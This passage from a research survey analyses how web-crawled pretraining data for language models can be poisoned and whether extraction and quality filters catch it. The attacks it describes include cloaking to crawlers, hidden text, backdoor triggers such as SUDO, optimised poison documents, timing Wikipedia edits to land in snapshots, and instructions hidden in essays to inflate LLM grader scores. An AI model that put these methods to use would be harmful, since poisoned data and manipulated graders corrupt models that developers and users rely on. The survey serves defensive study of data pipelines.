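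The study would have missed an attacker who checks network addresses and serves poison only to the real CCBot, because the researchers used the crawlers' names but not their addresses. It also looked at popular sites, where poison is unlikely. Site owners who use iocaine or Poison Fountain already serve crawlers different text from what readers see.

### Text that appears only after scripts run

Many sites send a nearly empty page that a script then fills in. Common Crawl stores the nearly empty version, so no extractor can recover the text later. This happened with one of the sites that Zhang and colleagues checked. A crawler that runs a full browser would capture the text.

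Some sites close this gap by preparing a finished copy of the page for crawlers. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2% to 0.6% of sites do this, depending on the AI crawler's name. An attacker can also exploit the gap with a script that deletes text as soon as the page loads. The reader never sees the text, but it is in the HTML that Common Crawl stores.

Scripts are an obstacle for an attacker who buys advertising to spread poisoned text. Advertising networks place adverts on thousands of sites without asking each publisher to approve the wording, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders for a script to fill, and another 6.9% were fragments that the team could not classify. There were 1,553 image banners, none with usable text.

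Running the scripts hardly helped. The team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser and found 40,746 slots. About 76% held an isolated frame, a separate page inside the page, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the surrounding text for security reasons. Another 5.6% contained text, but advertisers had written none of it. Two thirds of it was topic suggestions that Google generates when it has no advert to show, and the rest was stray program code.

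This result covers only adverts that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and adverts that publishers build into their own pages. The bank's text on the news site shows how such content can reach a crawler. Buying these placements one publisher at a time would be slow and leave a record of who paid.

### PDFs and scans

PDFs have a similar weakness. A PDF is a list of drawing instructions, and software can read the text in those instructions without drawing the page. Many academic papers contain prompts for language models in white type. *PhantomLint* showed in experiments that ChatGPT could read text placed outside the visible area of a page.

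Optical character recognition avoids much of this because it reads text from a picture of the visible page, but it can misread letters or run two columns together. Scanned documents also often contain an invisible layer of text from an earlier round of recognition, and a pipeline that uses this layer may store text that differs from what the picture shows.

### Defences at extraction and their costs

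The most direct defence is to open each page in a browser and compare the visible text with the extracted text. This would expose text hidden by styling and text that scripts delete. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page to load. At that rate, the roughly three billion pages in a Common Crawl crawl would take about 2,850 years of browser time, spread over many machines. A shorter wait would reduce this but miss slow scripts. The comparison would also flag harmless hidden text, such as answers that unfold on a click.

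A developer could save most of that effort by checking only the documents that pass every filter, about one in eighty for Dolma 3. But the page may have changed by then. About a third of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in page elements were gone when they looked again in January 2026.

Detecting pages made for crawlers requires a second visit under a different identity, from an address that the site does not associate with crawlers. Pages also change between visits, which can look like cloaking. When Chen and colleagues compared two copies fetched as the same browser, 7.2% of sites appeared to be cloaking. Their full method reduced this to 0.9% and still caught 97% of the changes they had planted on test pages. It needs at least four requests per page, three as a browser and one as the crawler, so it would roughly quadruple a crawler's traffic and is better suited to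 spot checks than to a whole crawl.

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to the pipeline as defences against planted comments, but they did not test any of them or estimate the cost. In one, the extractor would recognise comment sections and either remove them or filter them separately. Of the pages with comments that they found, 85% run on WordPress, so a few rules could cover most of them. But removing all comments would throw away useful discussion. The annotators for Ma and colleagues' benchmark counted user comments as main content, and the DCLM team used popular Reddit posts as examples of good text. Filtering comments separately would keep more of this material, but the filters would have to judge very short texts.

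Graf and colleagues also suggest flagging pages that let people post without an account, or giving them less weight, though this would penalise many harmless pages. Their third suggestion is to compare snapshots of a page over time and treat new user-submitted text as riskier. This requires an earlier snapshot, and Common Crawl generally archives only a sample of a site's pages. The check would also flag many harmless new comments, and an attacker can evade it by waiting until the earlier snapshot also contains the malicious text. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of pages where they had found instructions, 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained one. Comparing those pages with their year-old versions would therefore have flagged only about a third of them.

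## Can quality filters tell sound text from text that only looks sound?

The heuristic filters applied after extraction don't check a page's claims. The learned classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Dolma 3 score a page from its text alone, without looking anything up.

### What the filters measure

Many heuristic filters go back to the C4 dataset and to Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Gopher's rules apply to whole documents. They count words and symbols, check for common words such as "the", and require most words to contain a letter. They also drop repetitive documents, on the grounds that "excessive repetition is often linked with uninformative content" (quoted in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026). C4's rules mostly work line by line. They drop lines that mention JavaScript or a cookie policy or that lack a final punctuation mark. They also discard any page that contains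 a curly bracket, which is common in code.

Penedo and colleagues tested C4's main rules for FineWeb. The punctuation rule improved their test models most but deleted about 30% of the tokens, so they left it out and wrote a milder one. They judged each rule by benchmark scores, which a few hundred false pages would hardly change, so this method gives developers no reason to add a rule against such pages.

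A second kind of filter uses perplexity. For a text of N tokens, a language model gives each token t a probability based on the tokens before it, and

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The developers of CC-100, an older multilingual corpus, kept only text that had low perplexity under a simple model trained on Wikipedia. This works against gibberish, but a sentence that gives the wrong year for a battle is about as predictable as one that gives the right year.

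Learned quality classifiers are harder to interpret. DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a software library that represents a document by the words and short phrases in it and mostly ignores their order. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, worked out what a perfect classifier of this type would compute. If it learns to tell a reference corpus from ordinary web text, its score for a document x is

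s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding the document in the reference corpus and in the web text. A document that is ten times as probable in the reference corpus as in the web text scores 10/11, or about 0.91. Truth affects the score only if false statements are rarer in the reference corpus than on the web and the classifier can recognise them.

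Nait Saada and colleagues also checked whether such scores behave like a measure of quality. They first scrambled the order of tokens in some documents to create data of known quality. Models trained on the clean text predicted the scrambled text better than models trained on the scrambled text itself. When they ranked documents by classifier score instead, this pattern did not appear. They conclude that the score comes closer to measuring similarity in style or subject matter.

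FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts the grade a language model would give a page for educational value. Training on the pages it selected raised a model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%, so the classifier does select useful text, but style also affects its scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose by just over 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the documents went from a score of 2 or less to passing the usual threshold of 3.

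The grades that the classifier learns from may also be too generous. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to grade 100 documents by the same criteria, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The rewriting had changed these documents' scores a lot, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) contains the most direct test of whether a classifier's scores track truth. The researchers rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085), though with so many articles a large difference would have shown up. Topic affected scores far more. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those about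 Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food.

Some newer projects include accuracy in their quality criteria. The classifier for *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French language models, was trained on ratings that covered accuracy, clarity, grammar and depth. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) uses a language model to look for problems in training data and instructs it that good data should be "factually sound". Such criteria help only if the model applying them can recognise errors.

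### Faulty code from Poison Fountain

Zhang and colleagues tested whether filters detect errors that people can find. They used text and code from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds crawlers deliberately faulty material. After dropping a few unusable responses, they had 968 text documents and 1,003 code documents.

Annotators checked a sample of this output for references to nonexistent software functions, misuse of real functions, false facts, and broken logic, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. They found at least one of these defects in 66.5% of the 164 code documents and 69.6% of the 158 text documents. In one program, two branches are swapped, so it saves an empty value whenever it has real data. One text recommends a feature for Python 3.20, a version that does not exist.

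For the code, the team rebuilt the pipeline of StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming. It removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. Of the Poison Fountain code files, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of 2,000 raw files from GitHub and 95.3% of files from The Stack, an already curated corpus. Of the audited files that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

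Stricter mechanical checks would not have helped much. Poison Fountain code is 99.7% free of syntax errors, and only 3.0% of its references to outside software fail to resolve, compared with 10.0% in The Stack. Invented standard-library names appear in 3.4% of its Python files, about the same as the 3.8% in real code. The researchers tried to spot invented names by checking names against a list from half of The Stack, but this wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half.

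They also gave six language models the annotators' instructions. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Three models found roughly the right overall defect rate but flagged different documents than the annotators did. All six missed much of the broken logic and misused functions, which a reader can often spot only by following the whole document. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger one might do better. But a small classifier trained on ratings like these to judge accuracy would also learn their mistakes.

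There is no figure for ordinary code to compare with the 66.5%, because the annotators checked only Poison Fountain's output, and real GitHub files have bugs too. In addition, StarCoder2 draws on code repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository. A tool called Slopinator already automates this.

### Why the text pipelines disagree

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM text pipelines, each with its own extractor and thresholds. They ran the pipelines on Poison Fountain's text, on pages from two tarpits, and on several kinds of real text for comparison. The table gives the share of documents that the pipelines kept.

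| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

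The FineWeb and C4 filters both kept a larger share of Poison Fountain text than of raw web pages, but mostly because only 28.1% of the raw pages are in English. Of the raw pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. C4 therefore kept Poison Fountain text about as often as other English pages, while FineWeb kept it less than half as often.

FineWeb's result is stricter because of a rule unrelated to the errors. The rule comes from Gopher and drops documents in which too few words include a letter. It caused 97.2% of FineWeb's rejections of Poison Fountain documents. Most of this text imitates technical documentation, and the rule also removes genuine documentation. FineWeb kept 0.3% of 2,000 genuine documents from seven software projects and 1.6% of Poison Fountain's imitations. C4, which doesn't use the Gopher rules, kept about half of each.

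The text that passed FineWeb's filters was no more accurate than the rest. Of the 27 audited documents that passed, 23 (85%) were defective, compared with 69.6% before filtering, although with so few documents the increase could be due to chance.

DCLM's 0.1% is weak evidence of success because the pipeline also removed nearly everything else, including almost 99% of the documents already in FineWeb. When Zhang and colleagues used the classifier alone, 42.6% of Poison Fountain text scored above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. So did 89.7% of the pages from iocaine, which have no article text. In the full pipeline, the language check and the Gopher rules had removed all of the iocaine pages before they reached the classifier.

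The other scores don't identify the faulty text either. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored Poison Fountain text at 1.21 on average, slightly above the 1.14 for FineWeb documents. Median perplexity was 31 for Poison Fountain and 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that favours predictable text would rank the poison above real web pages.

### The same nonsense in different layouts

Nepenthes generates text that any reader would recognize as nonsense, yet nearly all of it passes the Gopher rules. Its generator imitates real text word by word, so the output has normal proportions of common words and symbols. Each pipeline removes most of the pages at a later step: FineWeb with its own rules, C4 with its punctuation rule, and DCLM with its classifier.

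Pages from a home-made tarpit on a blogger's site passed the filters much more often, though they contained the same kind of text. Of those in Common Crawl, 69.1% survived FineWeb's filters and 63.6% survived C4's. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page layout, filled it with generated text based on a book by Charles Darwin, and then changed one feature at a time.

| Page layout | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
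|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt layout | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the end of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Common words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| 60 links per page instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

The text is nonsense in every row, yet FineWeb's survival rate ranges from 0% to 91.9%. The effect of punctuation is expected, given FineWeb's rule about line endings. Extra links make no difference to FineWeb because its extractor removes them as navigation, whereas C4's converts the whole page to text and keeps them. C4 has no rule about symbols or common words, so those changes don't affect it.

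The C4 figures partly reflect the choice of book. C4's list of banned words rejected about half of the pages because Darwin discusses sexual selection. When the researchers used modern web text instead, 96.7% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters.

A learned classifier can catch nonsense that passes hand-written rules, but it does not always do so. DCLM's classifier rejected every page in the original layout but gave high scores to iocaine's lists of links.

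A perplexity filter would be more reliable here. Only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed such a filter after the HTML tags were removed. With the tags left in, 68.1% of the pages based on books passed, because tags are very predictable and lower the average perplexity. None of the four pipelines has a perplexity filter.

### Three published attacks

No one has shown that Poison Fountain changes a model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks that have been shown to do so. They paired each poisoned document with its clean original and compared how often the two versions passed the filters.

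- **Movie reviews:** 445 pairs, in which a rare word acts as the trigger for a backdoor in a text classifier.
- **TrojanPuzzle:** 180 pairs from an attack on models that complete code.
- **SUDO:** 2,000 pairs from an attack in which a trigger makes a chat model comply with harmful requests.

The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, whether the team ran whole pipelines or a series of individual filters. For the movie reviews, the trigger word lowered survival by 3.4 points in the series of filters, entirely because of the perplexity filter. It made no difference in the three text pipelines.

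Poisoned text sometimes survived filtering more often than the clean text. In the SUDO data, a full answer to a harmful request replaces a short refusal, and the Gopher rules accept longer text more often. Depending on the pipeline, the poisoned text's survival rate ranged from 5.9 points below the clean text's to 6.4 points above it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored the harmful answers 0.93 on average and the refusals 0.95.

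The movie review result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviews are short and a pipeline that dropped all of them, poisoned or clean, would also show a difference of zero. None of the three attacks targets pretraining on web pages. The comparison shows that these filters barely respond to the change that makes a document poisonous, but it doesn't show that the attacks would work if someone put the documents on the web.

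### Poison that filters do catch

Filters did much better against the poison in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way for the owner of a dataset to find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and plants documents that teach a model to connect the two. A model that later gives the response to the prompt has almost certainly trained on the data. An attacker could use the same method to plant something harmful.

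The secret itself never appears in the planted documents, so searching the corpus for it would find nothing. Bouaziz and colleagues instead use the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on a text changes the model's weights. They start with random tokens and adjust them step by step to maximise

cos(gradient from the secret, gradient from the planted text)

The cosine is 1 when both gradients point in the same direction. Training on the planted text then changes the model in roughly the same way as training on the secret would. Tokens can't change gradually, so the method works with a probability for every possible token at each position and picks actual tokens at the end.

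The planted documents made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the method worked on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For the largest model, the odds of such a match by chance were below 1 in 10⁵⁵. Benchmark scores stayed about the same.

The planted text is a jumble of unrelated words and fragments, and a quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every planted document as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would also catch these documents. They report an average perplexity of 8.6, which would be normal for readable English, so the figure is presumably a logarithm and the true perplexity is in the thousands.

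Filtering succeeded here, but the test was easy because Bouaziz and colleagues made no attempt to disguise the poison. They expect that further work could make it harder to spot. They also don't report how much ordinary text the classifier rated as low quality and would therefore discard if used as a defence.

This poison is unnatural, while Poison Fountain's is fluent. Unnatural poison has unusual words or word order, which a perplexity filter or a learned classifier can measure without using knowledge of the subject. Fluent poison is wrong only about the world or about what a program should do, so its wording need not be unusual. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting by a language model separates the two kinds in the same way.

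An attacker can't always make poisoned text fluent. The optimised documents in *Winter Soldier* work because of their exact tokens, so making them readable might ruin the effect. False claims and product preferences can be well written without becoming less effective. A backdoor can also be fluent if the trigger is short and the planted behaviour is ordinary prose, as in the SUDO data.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents started as ordinary text and ended in gibberish, a combination that Zhang and colleagues did not test. A filter that scores the whole document would probably reject many of them, but FineWeb-Edu's classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time. Unless a developer splits long pages into pieces, it would score the ordinary opening and might miss the gibberish.

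## Can an attacker change what a quality classifier treats as good?

A quality classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles its reference corpus. Most attackers would write poisoned text to score well on the existing classifier, but some might try to get text into the reference corpus. Pages similar to the planted text would then score higher, including pages the attacker writes later.

### How a reference corpus sets the standard

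A page's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page comes from the reference corpus rather than a random sample of the web. For DCLM, Li and colleagues used 200,000 documents of each kind. They kept a fixed share of pages, so whether a page was kept depended only on its rank, and an attacker who raised every page's score by the same amount would not have changed which pages were kept.

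The choice of examples that teach a quality classifier what counts as good has a large effect on models trained on the filtered text. When the DCLM team changed only those examples, the models scored 41.0 on the team's main benchmarks with instruction data and Reddit explanations, 37.5 with a mix like the one used for GPT-3, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone.

### Who can write to a reference corpus

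*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) lists the reference corpora of several older models. GPT-3's were Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Newer projects rely more on instruction data and on grades from language models.

| Reference examples | Model or corpus | Who can influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts | GPT-3 | Anyone with a website and a few Reddit accounts |
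| Wikipedia articles | GPT-3, PaLM, GLaM | Anyone, until an editor reverts the change |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA | Owners of those pages, and anyone who adds a citation |
| OpenHermes 2.5, instruction data written mostly by GPT-4 | DCLM, Dolma 3 | Its publisher, and the publishers of the datasets it draws on |
| Explain Like I'm Five | DCLM, Dolma 3 | Reddit users, through posts and votes |
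| WildChat, conversations with a free public chatbot | Dolma 3 | Anyone who used the chatbot |
| Crawled pages graded by Llama 3 | FineWeb-Edu | Anyone with a website, but the model sets the grade |

The DCLM team used a Reddit question only if its score was not negative, it had at least three comments and the best answer had a score of at least five. A few accounts working together could meet those conditions. But developers often reuse old copies of these datasets, which new Reddit posts can't change, so the attacker has to target a corpus that hasn't been collected yet.

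For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues picked the pages to be graded at random from one snapshot, so an attacker's share of the graded pages would on average equal the attacker's share of the snapshot. If that snapshot held about 220 million documents, as FineWeb's 2025 snapshots do, an attacker would need about 220,000 documents in it to supply 0.1% of the graded pages.

A pipeline can also produce its own reference corpus. In one variant of *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the developers used the highest-scoring part of their own dataset as examples of good text. Poisoned text that scored well in the first round would then help define what counts as good in the next.

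### How far a few planted examples can move the standard

A very small reference corpus can determine which of billions of pages a filter keeps. Nait Saada and colleagues filtered text from a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and their smallest reference corpus had about 2,250 school science questions. For the Turkish model in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a language model graded about 6,000 documents. The developers trained a classifier on these grades, then used about 480,000 of its decisions to train a faster one. The faster classifier agreed with the first on 94.4% of decisions in a new batch, so it would probably repeat any systematic error in the original grades.

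However, a small share of planted text does not change the classifier's whole standard of quality. The following example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of DCLM's classifier. Suppose the classifier divides each word's frequency in the reference corpus by its frequency on the web, then multiplies the ratios for all the words on a page to get the odds that the page is good.

Suppose a brand name appears in 20 of 200,000 reference documents and 20 of 200,000 web pages, so it has no effect on the score. An attacker then replaces 200 other reference documents, 0.1% of the total, with texts that mention the brand. The name now appears in 220 reference documents and still in 20 web pages, so it multiplies a page's odds by 220/20 = 11. A page that mentions the brand and used to score 0.30 (odds of 3 to 7) now has odds of 33 to 7 and scores 0.825.

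The scores of pages that don't mention the brand hardly change. If the word "because" was in 60,000 reference documents, it is now in at most 60,200, which multiplies a page's odds of being classed as good by no more than 1.003. The attack helps almost no pages except those that share a rare feature with the planted documents. Six planted documents would have about the same effect in a reference corpus of 6,000.

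The illustration overstates the effect on long pages, because DCLM's classifier averages over all the words on a page and one brand name would barely change the score. The attacker is also limited to features that the classifier measures, so planting false claims in ordinary words would not train it to give falsehoods higher scores.

Real classifiers pick up accidental features of their reference corpora. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) calculated how much individual words contribute to the score from DCLM's classifier. The words that raise it most include "Answer:", "assistant." and "ELI5", the abbreviation for the Reddit forum, while "Comment", "Posted" and "2012" lower it. Questions and answers from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, all scored in the top 5% when the *Gaperon* team inserted them into a web corpus.

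Length can become a criterion in the same way. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier preferred short documents because its reference corpus, OpenOrca, contained short ones. Changing the mix of lengths in the reference corpus did not remove the preference, which disappeared only when they also chose web examples of similar length.

The Apple team also found that this kind of filtering implicitly filters the reference corpus. The classifier ranks a document x by the ratio

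r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

and the developer keeps web pages for which r(x) is above a threshold τ. The probability of finding x in the kept data is then

p_kept(x) = w(x) × p_ref(x), where w(x) is proportional to 1/r(x) if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

A document that is about as common on the web as in the reference corpus has a low ratio, so a strict threshold sets its weight to zero. The filter then rejects similar pages, even though the document is one of the examples of good text.

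To test this, the researchers sorted a reference corpus of scientific text into ten bands by classifier score, and trained models on web data filtered more and more strictly. Stricter filtering made the models better at predicting the highest band and much worse at predicting the lowest. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by planting documents that look like ordinary web pages. The planted documents would need distinctive features, which might also make them easier to notice. People could look for them by reading through a reference corpus of 6,000 documents, but could hardly do the same with 200,000.

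A higher score can get a page accepted and also increase how many times it is repeated in the training data. The Dolma 3 team repeated its best pages up to seven times, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme with 20 quality bands. If a planted feature moved the attacker's pages up a few bands, the model would train on more copies of them.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

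The best-studied way to get text into a common reference source is the Wikipedia attack by Carlini and colleagues. Wikipedia started its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each took nearly a day. Because the software processed articles at a steady rate, the researchers could use the previous snapshot to predict when the next one would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

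An attacker has to edit Wikipedia shortly before the snapshot, so that editors don't have time to revert the change. The researchers combined their errors in predicting the snapshot's timing with 18 months of records of how quickly editors reverted changes. They estimated that with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because snapshots of smaller Wikipedias take less time and are more predictable.

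The team made no edits, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how well the attack would work in practice. The estimate is cautious in that it uses pessimistic assumptions about timing and allows only one attempt per article. But it ignores bans and limits on how fast a person can edit, which the researchers expect would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

The attack is a greater danger to models that train on Wikipedia than to classifiers that learn from it. Suppose a developer picks 200,000 reference documents at random from the roughly 7 million English articles. For 200 of them to contain the attacker's edits, as in the illustration, the attacker would need to have edits in about 7,000 articles in the snapshot. If 6.5% of attempts succeed, that would take more than 100,000 attempts, which Wikipedia's editors would surely notice.

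Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences for Wikipedia snapshots. The snapshot software could visit articles in random order over 24 hours. About 89.5% of articles would then be safe from an edit made at a random time, provided the attacker did not keep restoring it. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply later corrections from trusted editors. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither defence would stop a subtle error that editors overlook.

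### Misleading the model that grades the examples

When a language model grades the reference examples, an attacker can try to mislead it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes research in which adding certain phrases to a text greatly raised a model's score without improving the text. Perplexity filters catch only some of these phrases.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted forceful instructions to the grader into exam essays. A language model with a simple grading prompt gave these essays an average of 6.43 more points out of 27, and every essay gained at least 2. The prompt had no protection against such instructions, but the researchers say it could include a rule to ignore commands in the essay.

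A web page could contain the same kind of instruction, perhaps in text that styling hides from readers. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on the model and prompt that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu. Even if it worked, the attacker would need his pages in the random sample. A few wrong grades among the 410,000 used to train the classifier would also have little effect on how it scores pages unlike his own.

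Graders also have biases that no attacker planted. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz attribute much of the classifier's preference for Wikipedia-style text to the language model's grades. They found this preference in all 26 subject areas they tested. An attacker can exploit a bias like this without changing the reference corpus.

No public study appears to have tested a complete attack on a reference corpus, which would involve planting examples, retraining the classifier, filtering a web corpus with it and measuring the change in the final model. The nearest work is *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026), in which the attacker shapes the instruction data he supplies so that an automatic selection method picks more of it, but can't change the method itself.

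### Learning what a private reference set contains

An attacker may want to learn what is in a reference corpus instead of changing it. A hospital, for example, could keep confidential images out of a model's training data and use them only to select similar public images to train on. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed that the selection can still reveal which images were in the confidential set.

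The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the public data and the selection method, has a list of candidate images, and wants to find out which of them are in the private set. They tested two selection methods on a public pool of 12.8 million image-caption pairs.

With the simpler method, a public image's score is its similarity to the closest private image. An attacker who knows this score can look for the candidate private image whose similarity to the public image equals the score, and can rule out any candidate whose similarity is higher.

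An attacker who knows only which public images the developer selected can guess the private set, run the selection himself and correct his guess until the results match. This method recovered every private image that had influenced the scores. Many private images had no influence because they were not the closest match for any public image. These made up 98% of a set of medical images and 34% of a set of everyday objects.

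The other method, TRAK, estimates how much training on each public image would help with the private images, and averages this over the whole private set. This average hides individual images well only when the set is large, and sets of sensitive data are often small.

Wahdany and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who can access only the finished model. The attacker plants public images with odd additions to their captions, each chosen so that the developer will probably select it only if a certain private image is in the set. The attacker then checks whether the model has learned the odd caption. With the similarity method and 100 private satellite images, this identified up to 21.4% of the private images while wrongly flagging 1% of the other candidates. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the planted image was selected, without training a model each time. They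 confirmed separately that five planted images leave a detectable trace in a model trained on up to a million.

The paper's defence adds random noise to the selection using differential privacy, which limits how much any one private example can affect the result. The parameter ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε gives more protection. The table shows the share of private images that the attacker identified at the same 1% false-alarm rate, for a private set of 1,000 small photographs. Random guessing would identify 1%.

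| Selection method | No protection | ε = 100 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 98.4% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 100% | 33.2% | 1.7% |

The noise stopped these attacks almost completely at ε = 10, but the formal guarantee at that level is weak. One private example could still make some results about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely, so a better attack might succeed. Wahdany and colleagues leave open how much the noise reduces the quality of the selected data. Removing the most exposed images from the private set exposed others in their place.

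They did not test text classifiers. DCLM's classifier combines 200,000 examples into a set of word weights, which probably hides individual documents better than a similarity score does. But the weights can still reveal where the examples came from. Even if the DCLM team had kept its sources secret, anyone who found "ELI5" among the highest-weighted words could have guessed one of them.

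## Do strict thresholds and published recipes help the attacker?

A filter can remove most of the poisoned pages in a crawl and still raise their share of the corpus, if it removes an even larger fraction of the ordinary pages. A developer who raises a quality threshold to get a cleaner corpus may therefore increase the share of poisoned pages instead, depending on how those pages score.

### The enrichment factor

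Suppose that a share r of N documents is poison, and that a filter keeps poisoned documents at rate a and clean documents at rate b. It then keeps raN poisoned and (1 − r)bN clean documents, so the share of poison after filtering is

r′ = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

The enrichment factor is the new share divided by the old one:

E = r′/r = a / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Poison is usually a tiny part of a web crawl, so r is close to 0 and E is close to a/b. If one page in 100,000 is poison and the filter keeps 40% of the poison but only 10% of the clean pages, it removes 60% of the poison but quadruples its share, to about four in 100,000 of the remaining pages.

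The denominator of E is the fraction of all documents that the filter keeps, and the numerator, a, can't be more than 1. A filter that keeps 10% of documents can therefore enrich poison at most tenfold, and one that keeps 1% at most a hundredfold.

The table applies the formula to survival rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for the faulty text from Poison Fountain, and to the comments that Graf and colleagues planted in archived pages.

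| Filter | Poison kept | Comparison documents kept | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier alone | 42.6% | 11.2% of English crawl pages | 3.8 |
| FineWeb pipeline | 13.0% | 8.7% of raw crawl pages | 1.5 |
| C4 pipeline | 50.8% | 15.3% of raw crawl pages | 3.3 |
| DCLM pipeline | 0.1% | 0.2% of raw crawl pages | 0.5 |
| Dolma 3 filters, planted comments | 5.5% | 7.2% of the pages with their original comments | 0.8 |

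Much of the enrichment that whole pipelines produce comes from the language check. In the raw data, 28.1% of pages are in English, so a perfect language filter would enrich any English text 3.6-fold, whether true or false. Measured against the English pages alone, the enrichment factor for Poison Fountain text drops from 1.5 to 0.4 for FineWeb and from 3.3 to 1.1 for C4.

The factor of 0.5 for the DCLM pipeline is too uncertain to use, because it is based on one surviving poisoned document out of 968 and three or four surviving crawl pages out of 1,904. The factor of 0.8 for comments is not significantly different from 1.

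### Why one stage can enrich poison while the pipeline dilutes it

The enrichment factors of successive stages multiply, as long as each stage's rates refer to the documents that reached it:

E ≈ (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × (a₃/b₃) × …

Zhang and colleagues measured the 3.8 for DCLM's classifier by giving it all the Poison Fountain text directly, so it is not one of these factors. Other steps in the pipeline must have removed nearly all of that text, since the classifier alone would have kept 42.6% of it. The classifier alone would also enrich pages from the tarpit iocaine eightfold relative to English crawl pages, but none of them survived the whole pipeline.

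A developer who replaced the crude rules with the classifier, expecting a trained model to judge better, would lose this protection.

A single early stage can also cause enrichment. DCLM's pipeline kept 2.0% of the nonsense pages from the tarpit Nepenthes, about ten times its rate for raw crawl pages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to language. The language check passed 99.6% of the tarpit pages and 24.3% of the raw pages, and the classifier then accepted both at about the same rate.

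### What a stricter threshold does

To illustrate the effect of strictness with invented numbers, suppose that the quality scores of clean pages follow a bell curve, and that the scores of 1,000 poisoned pages follow the same curve shifted up by half a standard deviation.

| Clean pages kept | Poisoned pages kept | Enrichment factor | Poisoned pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 | 691 |
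| 10% | 22% | 2.2 | 217 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 34 |

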